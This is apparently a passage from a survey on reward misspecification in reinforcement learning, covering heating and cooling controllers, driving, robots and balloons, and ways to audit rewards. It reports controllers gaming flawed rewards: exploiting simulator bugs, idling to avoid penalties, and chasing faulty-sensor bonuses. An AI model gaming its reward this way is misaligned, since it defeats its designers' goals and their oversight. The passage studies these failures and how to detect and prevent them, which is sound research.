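The penalty on situations and actions prevented the collapse in all three simulators. It closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, perhaps from the theory.

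This is good evidence for treating a written reward as a guide to the goal mainly in familiar situations. The method doesn't have to identify the missing part of the goal, but it needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and it discourages unfamiliar improvements as well as unfamiliar harm.

### Doing nothing

If a reward penalises resource use, the simplest way for a controller to avoid the penalty is to do nothing. Earlier sections described a simulated robot that stood still when the penalty on motor torque was too large, and small-office controllers that switched off the heating and cooling. A multiplied reward that turns negative outside the band can instead encourage the controller to waste the resource.

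Controllers can also exploit a fault in the simulator to earn reward by doing nothing. In one version of *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while firing as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and scored more points in the real game. But some controllers exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulation continued, so they earned a high reward for surviving without firing.

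A score can also be misleading when the system being scored did not learn by trial and error. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that learns from recorded traffic and generates the movements of simulated vehicles. Its users can steer the vehicles towards higher scores for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. The speed score subtracts a penalty for moving or turning quickly, so a stationary vehicle gets the best score.

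When the researchers steered an early version towards a higher speed score, the score rose by 51.3, about six times as much as in the final version. But 75.9% of the vehicles had almost stopped, moving less than 0.1 m per step, and the average speed was 61% of that in the recorded traffic, compared with 94.7% in the final version. The early version would have looked far better on the speed score alone, so the researchers recommend reading such scores together with checks on whether the movement is plausible.

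Treating the safe band as a constraint removes this loophole if the controller can meet the limit, because a heater that stays off in winter will violate the constraint. Limiting the resource instead leaves the loophole open, since a robot can stay within a torque limit by standing still, unless the reward for moving is large enough to make walking worthwhile.

### Faulty sensors

Some rewards contain the right formula but receive the wrong measurements. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, deliberately built faults of this kind into three simulated robots:

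- A robot arm should reach for a target, but it receives a bonus of 50 if it holds its tip in a small area for 15 steps in a row. The area acts like a button that tampers with the reward.
- A four-legged robot should run forward. If it runs fast enough and hits the ground hard enough, it receives a bonus of ten times the contact force, in imitation of an overloaded motion sensor.
- A two-legged robot should also run forward. It receives a bonus if its front end dips close to the ground at high speed, in imitation of an optical speed sensor that fails at short range.

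A standard learning algorithm pursued these bonuses at the expense of the task. With the robot arm, it consistently found the button once a target happened to appear in the same area.

The researchers' safeguard examines suspicious experiences before the controller learns from them:

1. Train an initial estimate of the reward on data that contain no exploitation. For the three robots, random movements were enough.
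2. Whenever a new reward differs from the estimate by more than a set threshold, make two copies of the learner.
3. Train one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
4. Simulate both resulting controllers and score them with the current estimate of long-term reward.
5. Keep the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise discard the experience and restart the episode.

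A single update barely changes behaviour, so the copies need many updates before the comparison can detect much difference. The proof allows for errors in the estimated return. If the estimate is always within ε of the true return, the safeguard rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

Across the three robots and four grid worlds, with ten runs of each, the safeguard performed about as well as training on the true reward. Training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the safeguard. A simpler method, which learns the reward from the initial data and never updates it, did equally well on five of the seven tasks. On one of the other two, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with the four-legged robot, the controller exploited errors in the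 fixed reward estimate, so its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

The safeguard would probably miss the fault in the earlier example, where a thermometer hangs just above a heater. The estimated reward would rely on the same false reading of 20 °C, so nothing would look suspicious. One of the grid worlds has a similar fault, a bucket that makes every tomato appear watered. There the safeguard worked only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. In the heater example, a second thermometer across the room could supply the missing information.

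A temperature constraint that used the faulty thermometer would fail in the same way as a penalty, so this kind of fault isn't a reason to prefer either one. It better supports methods that act cautiously when sensors disagree, as inverse reward design does.

Opryshko and colleagues also criticise the approach of staying close to a base policy. They calculated whether any strength of penalty for diverging from a cautious base policy would rank the best behaviour above both that policy and one that exploited the reward. In a grid world about collecting rocks and diamonds, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In the other three tasks, the share of runs with a suitable strength ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and on how the researchers modelled random actions and measured divergence. The researchers only compared scores and did not train new policies under the penalty. Their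 results suggest that the approach works poorly when the best behaviour is very different from the base policy.

The safeguard's weakness is that it depends on the starting estimate giving exploitation a low score. In the boat-racing game where an agent circled for points, a starting estimate that had already learned to value those points would let the circling continue.

### Language models as controllers

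A designer who uses a language model as the controller can describe the task in words instead of writing a numerical reward. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares five models' plans for an enclosure with a heater and a fan. The enclosure was at 25 °C, and the target and the surrounding air were at 20 °C. The models were meant to reach the target while using the fan as little as possible.

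| Model | Heater | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | Off | Off |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | Full power | Off |
| Mistral-7B | Off | On |
| Qwen-3 14B | Off | On |
| GPT-4o | Off | Off |

Phi-4 Mini's plan was to heat the enclosure to cool it, a mistake about cause and effect that no change to the objective would correct. Gemma-3's output stated that the temperature had to fall but included no step to lower it, which happened to be reasonable because the surrounding air was cooler. GPT-4o chose the same settings on the grounds that the enclosure would cool towards the target by itself.

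GPT-4o's plan uses the least energy, while the plans that use the fan shorten the time above the target. Which is better depends on how much fan use a faster return to the target is worth, and an instruction to minimise fan use doesn't specify this. A written instruction can therefore leave the trade-off to the model, just as an unexamined weight leaves it to chance. The plans cover only one starting temperature, so they don't show how often language models fail at such tasks or whether they drift out of a band over a long run. All five models are also much weaker than the strongest current ones.

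### Whether more capable learners game more

Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' ability by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer control over their actions or better information. In *Riverraid*, where the penalty for jerky movement was too small, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control left the proxy score about the same but reduced the true one. In the pandemic simulator, more testing for infections gave the controller better information and slightly lowered the true score.

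With four of the nine flawed rewards, the goal score did not fall as networks grew. In the *Riverraid* version that discouraged firing, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy reward and the goal score. Greater capability can help a learner follow a good proxy as well as exploit a bad one.

More recent studies also give mixed results, although none isolates the effect of the controller's ability. In the 2026 experiments with faulty sensors, a robot had to run quickly before it could trigger the false bonuses, so random movements almost never revealed them. A designer who tested only a weak controller would have concluded that the reward was safe. In the 2025 study of reward repair, much longer training on a repaired insulin reward made the controller worse.

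Stronger optimisation has also coincided with better control. The early version of the traffic program stopped far more vehicles than the final one, but Lu and colleagues changed its training and scoring between versions, so longer training may not explain the improvement. In the 2026 building competition described earlier, the reward was close enough to the goal that stronger optimisation helped, and planners with an accurate model kept to the comfort band much better than less effective learners did.

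The evidence best supports the view that greater ability magnifies an existing mismatch between the reward and the intended goal. Designers therefore have reason to repeat their tests whenever they enlarge a network, train it for longer or give it new controls. Gradual trends may not give enough warning, as the sudden drops in the traffic and pandemic simulators show. The original insulin case was more predictable, because larger networks spent more on treatment without a sudden change in behaviour.

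## How rewards and savings figures are misread

People can misread a reward even when no controller has gamed it. Papers often summarize a result as a weight, an average return and a percentage of energy saved. These figures depend on scales and comparisons that readers have to find elsewhere in the paper, and sometimes can't.

### Equal weights with unequal prices

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, trained a controller to cool a simulated data centre with two zones and a safe band of 20 to 26 °C. Their reward for each step is

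reward = −α·w·(E/E_max) − β·(1 − w)·(D/T_max)

Here E is the power used for heating and cooling, and D is the total degrees by which the two zones are outside the band. Dividing by E_max and T_max turns both into fractions of a maximum. The reward penalizes power use far more heavily than excursions, even though the weight w of 0.5 looks like an even balance. With α at 1 and β at 0.005, running at maximum power subtracts 0.5 from the reward, while the largest excursion subtracts only 0.0025.

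Setting the two penalties equal gives the exchange rate:

power worth one degree = 0.005 × E_max / T_max

The paper gives no values for E_max and T_max. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses the same reward and constants, describes them only as limits observed in the simulator. If they were 40 kW and 10 degrees, the reward would penalize one degree outside the band as much as 20 W of power use. Sinergym's default penalty for one degree is equivalent to 10 kW, or 500 times as much. To match the default, E_max would have to be 2,000 kW for every degree of T_max. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, controllers of the same simulated building used only 6 to 27 kW on average.

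*ADAPT* calls its temperature term a "hard penalty", but the term is very weak with the printed constants. At 20 W per degree, a perfect optimiser would let the servers overheat whenever this saved a little power. Yet Yang and colleagues report that their controller had the smallest temperature violations and the largest savings of all the methods they compared. The controller chose from a fixed list of temperature setpoints, which may have kept the zones near the band whatever the reward. The researchers may also have trained with different constants from those they printed.

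*DCoPilot* (2026) includes an AI-generated reward for data-centre cooling. The reward starts at 1, subtracts 0.2 for each degree away from a target temperature, and subtracts the power divided by 100,000 and multiplied by a weight of 0.5. If the power is in watts, a deviation of one degree lowers the reward as much as 40 kW of power does.

| Reward | Power weight | Power worth one degree |
|---|---|---|
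| Yang and colleagues | 0.5 | 20 W, with the maxima assumed above |
| Sinergym default | 0.5 | 10 kW |
| *DCoPilot* | 0.5 | 40 kW |

In *DCoPilot*, the penalty for further overheating also disappears once the room is hot enough, because the code sets a minimum reward of −1. At a total power of 100 kW, the reward reaches that minimum when the room is 7.5 degrees off target.

### What an average leaves out

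An excursion total of 28 degree-hours over 14 days could mean that the room was 0.08 °C outside the band throughout, which nobody would notice. It could also mean that the room was 7 °C outside the band for four hours and within it the rest of the time. In a data centre with an upper limit of 26 °C, that would mean four hours at 33 °C. Yang and colleagues report excursions as a monthly mean of the two zones' combined violation, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

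Averages over people hide similar differences. In a second experiment, with a simulated office, Yang and colleagues measured comfort with a standard formula that predicts the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied. Their controller scored 7.08%, averaged over everyone present. The formula never gives less than 5%, even in ideal conditions. With twelve people in the building, an average of 7.08% could mean that everyone is fairly comfortable, or that eleven people are in ideal conditions and one is in a room where the formula predicts that 30% of people would be dissatisfied.

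The share of time outside the band can make a controller look worse than it is, because it ignores the size of each excursion. *An experimental evaluation* tested TD3, a standard learning algorithm, on the data centre in a hot climate with a band of 18 to 27 °C. The temperature was outside the band 14.9% of the time with TD3 and 0.003% of the time, or about one 15-minute step a year, with a rule-based controller. But TD3's excursions were always smaller than 0.7 °C.

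An annual figure for time outside the band can also hide a bad season. In the same study, TD3 left the office outside the band 33.4% of the time in a mixed climate. The office has a warmer comfort band from June to September, and those four months make up 33.4% of the year. The match suggests that TD3 kept the office within the band for eight months and outside it for nearly the whole summer. The researchers also found that learned controllers adapted poorly to the summer band.

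### Returns on different scales

A return can rise without any change in the building. In the hot-climate office, a controller trained with SAC had an average reward of −0.454 per step and used 5,860 W. With Sinergym's default scaling, power accounts for 0.293 of the penalty and temperature for 0.161. Rescoring the same behaviour with a comfort weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 raises the average reward to −0.388.

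The researchers report that rewards in the office generally improved as they gave comfort more weight. Unless they scored every controller with the same weights, some of that improvement comes from the change in how the reward was calculated rather than from better control.

The scale of the reward also changes with climate. The SAC controller trained in the hot climate scored −0.454 there and −0.258 in a cool one, but its control hadn't improved. In the cool climate, it scored below both a controller trained there (−0.226) and the rule-based controller (−0.198). The researchers warn that a reward of about −0.4 in hot weather could be comparable to −0.2 in cool weather. Comparing different controllers in one climate is safer than comparing one controller across climates.

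A reward can change scale during training. One Sinergym reward divides energy and discomfort by estimates of their maximum values, which it updates with a moving average. According to the documentation, this version is less accurate early in a simulation. A learning curve that rises over the first few episodes may therefore partly reflect the changing estimates.

Even when two returns share a scale, their ranking holds only for the relative weight that the reward gives to power and temperature. In the data centre, TD3 earned more than the rule-based controller in all three climates. The published averages are detailed enough to find the temperature weight at which this would no longer be true. The rule-based controller almost never left the band, so nearly all of its penalty comes from power. In the hot climate it used 25,638 W, which subtracts 1.282 at the default scaling and matches the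 reported figure. TD3's power accounts for 1.201 of its 1.216 penalty. The remaining 0.015 corresponds to an average excursion of about 0.03 °C, if the temperature scaling was also the default.

| Climate | Power TD3 saved | Average excursion | Price at which the controllers tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 366 W (5.5%) | 0.027 °C | 14 kW per degree |
| Mixed | 693 W (4.0%) | 0.027 °C | 26 kW per degree |
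| Hot | 1,616 W (6.3%) | 0.030 °C | 54 kW per degree |

The reward used a penalty of 10 kW per degree. If the penalty were about 40% higher, the rule-based controller would lead in the cool climate, and at 40 kW per degree it would lead in two climates out of three. TD3 might lead again after retraining with the new penalty, since it could learn to stay further inside the band.

### Conservation that the reward doesn't ask for

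Readers can assume that a reward includes a goal when it doesn't. Saunders and colleagues write that they trained their balloon controller to minimise its use of helium and sand while maximising its time near the target, and they conclude that it does both. But the reward given in their paper depends only on distance from the target.

The incentive to save supplies comes from episodes ending early when the balloon runs out. A full episode lasts three days, or 216 steps of 20 minutes. Every step earns a positive reward, so a balloon that runs out after two days loses whatever it would have earned in the last 72 steps. This applies even when the balloon is far from its target. The controller averaged about 110 points per episode and spent 25% of its time within 50 km of the target. That time is worth about 54 points, so roughly half of its score came from outside the radius.

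This gives the controller an incentive to make its supplies last three days, but not to save any beyond that. A balloon with nine-tenths of its sand left at the end scores the same as one that follows the same path but drops its last sand in the final minutes. On a six-day mission, the second balloon could not climb for the last three days.

The published evidence fits rationing better than minimising. After about 25 training episodes, the controller rarely ran out early. Saunders and colleagues also compare one of its flights with one by an untrained controller, which quickly used up its supplies and drifted away. To show that the trained controller minimises its use of supplies, they would need to compare what it has left over with what remains for another controller that stays near the target equally well.

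Saunders and colleagues also set minimum amounts for each release of helium or sand, to stop the controller from exploiting the simulator with impractically small releases. The rule was not meant to conserve helium or sand, although it looks like it was. If the calculated release is below the minimum, the balloon does nothing. This created a loophole that could let the balloon fly beyond its altitude limits, so the researchers made a balloon outside the limits hold its altitude until the controller chooses an action that brings it back.

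The paper doesn't give the minimum amounts, and their effect on total consumption is unclear. The minimums save supplies by preventing small releases, but a controller that needs only a slight correction may have to release more than necessary.

### Savings and their baselines

A percentage saving depends as much on the old controller as on the new one, and it means little if the two keep different temperatures. *An experimental evaluation* reports that a controller that chose an office's setpoints at random used 17–25% less power than the rule-based one. It also left the office outside the comfort band about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as the rule-based controller did.

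TD3 achieved savings of 4–6% in the data centre, but in the hot climate it ran closer to the upper temperature limit than the rule-based controller did. Part of the saving may therefore come from accepting warmer air rather than from better control. Researchers could measure that part by raising the rule-based controller's setpoints until it ran equally close to the limit, then comparing the two controllers again.

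From June to September, the office baseline used setpoints of 26 °C for heating and 29 °C for cooling, although the study defined comfort in those months as 23 to 26 °C. Cooling to 29 °C takes less electricity than cooling to 26 °C, so in hot weather the learned controllers' energy savings probably looked smaller than they would have against a controller that aimed for the comfort band.

Yang and colleagues report that their controller used 11.2% less energy than the best competing method in a simulated office. They trained every method both with and without an extra penalty for changing fan speeds. The 11.2% figure comes from the controllers trained with the penalty, which made most of the competing methods less efficient.

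| | Without fan penalty | With fan penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best competitor's energy | 149.34 kWh | 154.96 kWh |
| Their controller's energy | 138.03 kWh | 137.63 kWh |
| Best competitor's predicted dissatisfaction | 9.88% | 12.83% |
| Their controller's predicted dissatisfaction | 7.08% | 7.16% |

The 11.2% saving compares the two energy figures in the last column. Against the best competitor trained without the penalty, the same controller saves 7.8%, so about three of the eleven percentage points come from energy that the penalty added to the baseline. The reported reduction in discomfort likewise falls from 44.2% to 27.5%. The energy saving also depends on the choice of competitor, and is 19.6% against a planner that was trained with the fan penalty and used 171.08 kWh.

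The published comparison is fair for an operator who wants the fans to run smoothly, because every method had the same penalty. An operator who cares only about energy and comfort would install a competing method trained without that penalty, so the relevant saving for that operator is 7.8%.

Reported savings also depend on which energy the researchers count. The office in *An experimental evaluation* has gas heating, but the reward and the results include only electricity. A controller could therefore appear to save energy in winter while burning more gas.

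In a data centre, the servers' own power use can reverse which setpoint saves energy. A Sinergym user reported this in a forum question, *2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* (2023). The lowest cooling setpoint saved the most energy in the simulator because the servers' power use fell by much more than the cooling power rose. The user asked whether this was a flaw in the model. In that simulator, a reward that counts all power, like the one in *DCoPilot*, favours colder rooms, while one that counts only heating and cooling favours warmer rooms.

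### What a report should state

A useful report states how far and for how long the system left the safe band, how much of the resource it used, what baseline it was compared with, and the reward's weights with their units. TD3's result in the hot-climate data centre is used as an example below, and some of the figures are calculated from the published averages and Sinergym's default scaling.

| Item | Result for TD3 |
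|---|---|
| Safe band | 18–27 °C |
| Time outside | 14.9% of the year, or about 1,300 hours |
| Size of excursions | Always too warm, by less than 0.7 °C and by about 0.2 °C on average |
| Total excursion | About 260 degree-hours a year |
| Resource use | 24.0 kW on average for heating and cooling, excluding the servers |
| Baseline | A rule-based controller using 25.6 kW, outside the band about 15 minutes a year |
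| Weights and scales | 0.5 for each part, with 0.0001 per watt and 1 per degree |
| Exchange rate | 10 kWh per degree-hour |

Stating the exchange rate in ordinary units saves readers from working it out. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* does this, equating 1% more time in comfort with 300 W. Readers can check a stated rate by recalculating a few published returns from the energy and excursion figures.

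The table still doesn't show the length of the longest excursion. TD3's 1,300 warm hours could be about three and a half hours every day of the year or 54 days without a break, and equipment that tolerates short daily excursions might not tolerate a continuous one that long.

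## How designers check a reward against the goal

Designers can find many mistakes in a reward by arithmetic, before any training. They can start by converting the weights into an exchange rate, such as kilowatt-hours per degree-hour, and asking whether anyone would accept that trade. They can then imagine a few trajectories, such as whole nights or flights, and rank them by hand. If their rewards give a different order, the reward needs changing. Tests on a trained controller take far more computing time, but they can reveal behaviour that nobody imagined.

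### Three nights in the heated room

Take the heated room on a night when it is 0 °C outdoors. Holding it at 20 °C uses 2 kWh per hour, each extra degree stores 1 kWh of heat, and the heater's full power is 4 kW. The safe band is 20 to 24 °C. The designer imagines three ways of getting from 10 pm to 6 am:

- **Steady:** the heater holds the room at 20 °C.
- **Off:** the heater stays off and the room cools to 9 °C.
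- **Overheated:** the heater runs at full power until about 2:45 am, when the room reaches 27.6 °C. It then switches off, and the room coasts back to 20 °C by 6 am.

The designer prefers the steady night and would rather have a stuffy bedroom than one at 9 °C, so the intended order is steady, overheated, off. The reward subtracts the energy used plus w for each degree-hour outside the band. These are the total penalties at three weights:

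| Night | Energy (kWh) | Degree-hours outside | w = 0.05 | w = 0.15 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Overheated | 19.1 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 26.4 |
| Off | 11.0 | 49.9 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 60.9 |

At a weight of 0.05, leaving the heater off has the smallest penalty. At 0.15, the steady night ranks first, but the 9 °C night still ranks above the stuffy one. At any weight above 0.19, the nights rank in the intended order.

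A small change to the steady night gives an upper limit on the weight, which these nights do not set. Suppose someone opens a door and the room falls below 20 °C for a total of 0.2 degree-hours. Holding the room at 21 °C all night would have prevented this but used an extra 0.8 kWh. A designer who thinks that wasteful needs a weight below 4 kWh per degree-hour (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so the acceptable range is 0.19 to 4. With Sinergym's default of 10, which is above this range, the warmer room would get the higher reward.

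The energy figure for the night with the heater off is the 11 kWh needed to warm the room back to 20 °C afterwards. If the training episode ended at 6 am, the reward would not count this energy. At a weight of 0.25, the penalty would then be 12.5, less than the 16 for steady heating, so the reward would wrongly favour leaving the heater off. The same weight ranks the two options correctly when the reheating counts. The designer therefore has to score imagined trajectories exactly as the training software will, ending each one at the same point.

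### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give eight checks of this kind. The examples below adapt them to heating.

| What to look for | Example in a heated room |
|---|---|
| Reward for a method instead of an outcome | A bonus for keeping the heater off at noon, which discourages heating early |
| An order that people would reject | A night at 9 °C scores above a steady 20 °C |
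| Too much tolerance of risk | A small energy saving outweighs a real chance of frozen pipes |
| A loophole that training finds | Bursts of heat warm the thermometer but not the room |
| A missing outcome | Nothing in the formula measures stale air |
| An outcome that counts twice | Separate charges for kilowatt-hours and for the electricity bill |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts weights until one algorithm performs well |
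| An incomplete description | The published paper omits the discount factor or the length of a step |

The top four rows describe faults in the reward, and the bottom four are warning signs that call for a closer look.

Knox and his co-authors applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine rewards had enough detail for this comparison, and seven of them gave the crashing car the higher score. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, shows how this can happen with a simple example. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while the parked car ends with 0.

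The two remaining rewards put the crash below staying parked, but not far enough below. To measure this, the researchers calculated each reward's indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash costs 50 and staying parked earns 0. Five successes then offset one crash, so driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes on almost one trip in six. With 10 km trips and crashes at the halfway point, that is one crash every 55 km. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

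The same calculation works for rare disasters in a building. If turning off the heating in an empty house saves 5 kWh a night and the reward subtracts 100 for frozen pipes, turning it off earns more reward on average whenever the chance of freezing is below 5%. A homeowner who would accept one freeze in 10,000 nights needs a penalty of 50,000. Knox warns in slides that clipping can undo such a penalty. Training software that limits every reward to between −1 and 1 would reduce the 50,000 penalty to 1.

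One objection to a large crash penalty is that it can teach an untrained controller to do nothing, because any attempt it makes to drive ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a controller that already drives acceptably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the controller improves. Either way, the final reward still has the right risk tolerance.

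Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Designers use this technique, called reward shaping, to speed up learning. But a penalty for changing lanes can also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The researchers studied eight of these 13 papers closely, and none explicitly described which part of its reward was shaping and which part represented the true goal. Only one of the ten papers they examined in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

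A reward can pass all these comparisons and still fail on a trajectory that nobody thought of. The checks also require people to agree on which outcome is better. Most people would choose a parked car over a crash, but members of a household may disagree about whether 19 °C at night is worse than a higher bill.

### A score for agreement with people

With a dozen trajectories there are 66 pairs to compare, too many to keep track of by eye. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, condense the comparison into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

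coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The three nights in the heated room form three pairs, with no ties. A weight of 0.05 gets only one pair right, for a score of (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A weight of 0.15 gets two right and scores 0.33, and any weight above 0.19 gets all three right and scores 1.

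The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of rewards. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time with only the formulas, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had a chart of the two rankings as well. They also rated the work less demanding, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. However, the expert ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, so it contained no human error, and the reported times don't include producing such a ranking.

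*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see how their current weights scored both clips in a pair, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights also remained slow. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

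A reward can have a high coefficient despite a serious error, because every pair counts equally. Ranking two pleasant evenings in the wrong order lowers the coefficient as much as ranking a frozen house above a warm one. The coefficient can also fail to distinguish between very different rewards, since weights of 0.2 and 200 both score 1 on the three nights. Which trajectories are compared therefore matters more than how many. Muslimani and her co-authors recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from partly trained agents with different rewards. In their grid world, the coefficients from 12 such trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

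### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sometimes a designer already has a reward they trust, such as a detailed model of comfort that is too slow to use in training, and wants to know how closely a simpler formula matches it. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because a reward in dollars and the same reward in cents lead to identical behaviour even though their values differ by a factor of 100.

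Some additions to the reward also change its values without changing the best policy. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation a value Φ and adds γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is the room's temperature, the controller receives a bonus as the room warms and an offsetting penalty as it cools. Over an unlimited period, the discounted bonuses and penalties sum to a constant that depends only on the starting temperature.

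Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change:

1. Choose a broad sample of transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation.
2. Convert both rewards to a standard form that cancels any potential-based shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards across the sample.
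4. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1. No training is necessary. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return a designer loses by optimising one reward instead of the other:

loss ≤ 16 · K · size of the reward · distance / (1 − γ)

K allows for the best controllers visiting some transitions more often than the sample does.

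This guarantee can be very weak in practice. Suppose the simple formula differs from the detailed one only in omitting a penalty for freezing, which is five times the reward's ordinary standard deviation and applies to one sampled transition in 10,000. Leaving aside the conversion to standard form, the distance is only 0.025, which looks excellent. But a controller that often let the house freeze would encounter those transitions thousands of times as often as they occur in the sample, so K would be in the thousands and the limit on the loss would be too high to be useful.

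EPIC also evaluates transitions that can't happen, such as a room jumping from 5 to 25 °C in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a reward learned from data may give meaningless values for such transitions, and proposes a distance that accounts for how the equipment behaves. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that also do this. To calculate one, the designer puts both rewards into a standard form for the environment, divides each by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. This requires knowing, or being able to sample, how the building responds to each action. The paper proves upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss of return, both of which depend on the distance. This guarantee covers any two policies, whereas EPIC's covers only the best policy for each reward.

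Neither measure can show whether a reward is right without a trusted reward to compare it with. A designer who has only two drafts can measure how far apart they are, but both could be wrong in the same way. Gleave and colleagues suggest that if several methods of learning a reward arrive at similar results, those results are more likely to be right. This agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods learned from the readings of the same faulty thermometer.

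### Testing the trained controller

Most designers judge a reward by training a controller and watching what it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that poor training can make a good reward look bad, and that a bad reward can look good because a test shows only which of the available outcomes the controller picks. For example, a fixed penalty can hold the room at 20 °C in mild weather but favour leaving the heater off when the heater is too weak to reach the band.

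The simplest safeguard is to record each part of the reward separately. If the total improves by 5, the controller may have saved 8 kWh while the band penalty grew by 3, which the designer may or may not want. For shaping, Knox's slides similarly recommend plotting the return from the true reward and the return with shaping as separate curves. If only the shaped return rises, the controller is learning to collect the extra rewards that shaping adds.

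Measuring task success as well as reward helps to identify how a reward has failed. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with robotic hands. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the robot earned a high reward while failing the task. With a further 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's, both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero, so the robot had learned nothing useful. Only this second kind of failure could have been detected from the reward alone.

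Designers can also check measures that the reward leaves out. For a heating controller, these could include the longest excursion outside the safe band, the temperature of the coldest room and the number of times the compressor starts. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated robot scratching a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Watching the robot on video would be a poor way to catch this, because video doesn't show force. Once a designer starts adjusting the reward to improve a measure, that measure no longer provides an independent test, so some are worth keeping back until the end.

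Designers can tell a faulty reward from faulty training by sweeping the weight on excursions, which means training a controller at each of several weights. With perfect optimisation, raising this weight never increases the total excursion that the reward counts. If the measured excursion rises anyway, either the training is at fault or the test is too short. A sweep doesn't detect a term missing from the reward, because every controller in the sweep is trained without it.

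The designer should also test the controller under harder conditions. The heated room could have a weaker heater, a colder winter or an open window, and a balloon could have a battery with half the capacity. When resources are scarce, the controller has to choose between imperfect outcomes, and the reward may rank them in the wrong order. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues let users switch a building to another climate and vary the weather between episodes. However, their weather files describe typical years, so small variations around them are unlikely to produce an exceptional winter.

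A flaw in a reward can show up in conditions that look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose a flaw in a driving reward. In one of the environments it found, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A simulated designer who used such environments to revise the reward did better than one who used random environments or those that a simple rule rated as hard.

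Finally, designers can compare learners by repeating the tests with a larger network or longer training. This can reveal gaming that a weaker controller never discovered, including the sudden drops in performance on the goal seen in some simulators. It does not show how a still stronger learner would behave.

### How experts overfit rewards by trial and error

Designers usually change the reward again after these tests, and repeating this process has its own dangers. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 specialists and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning do the same for the grid world where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination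 of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

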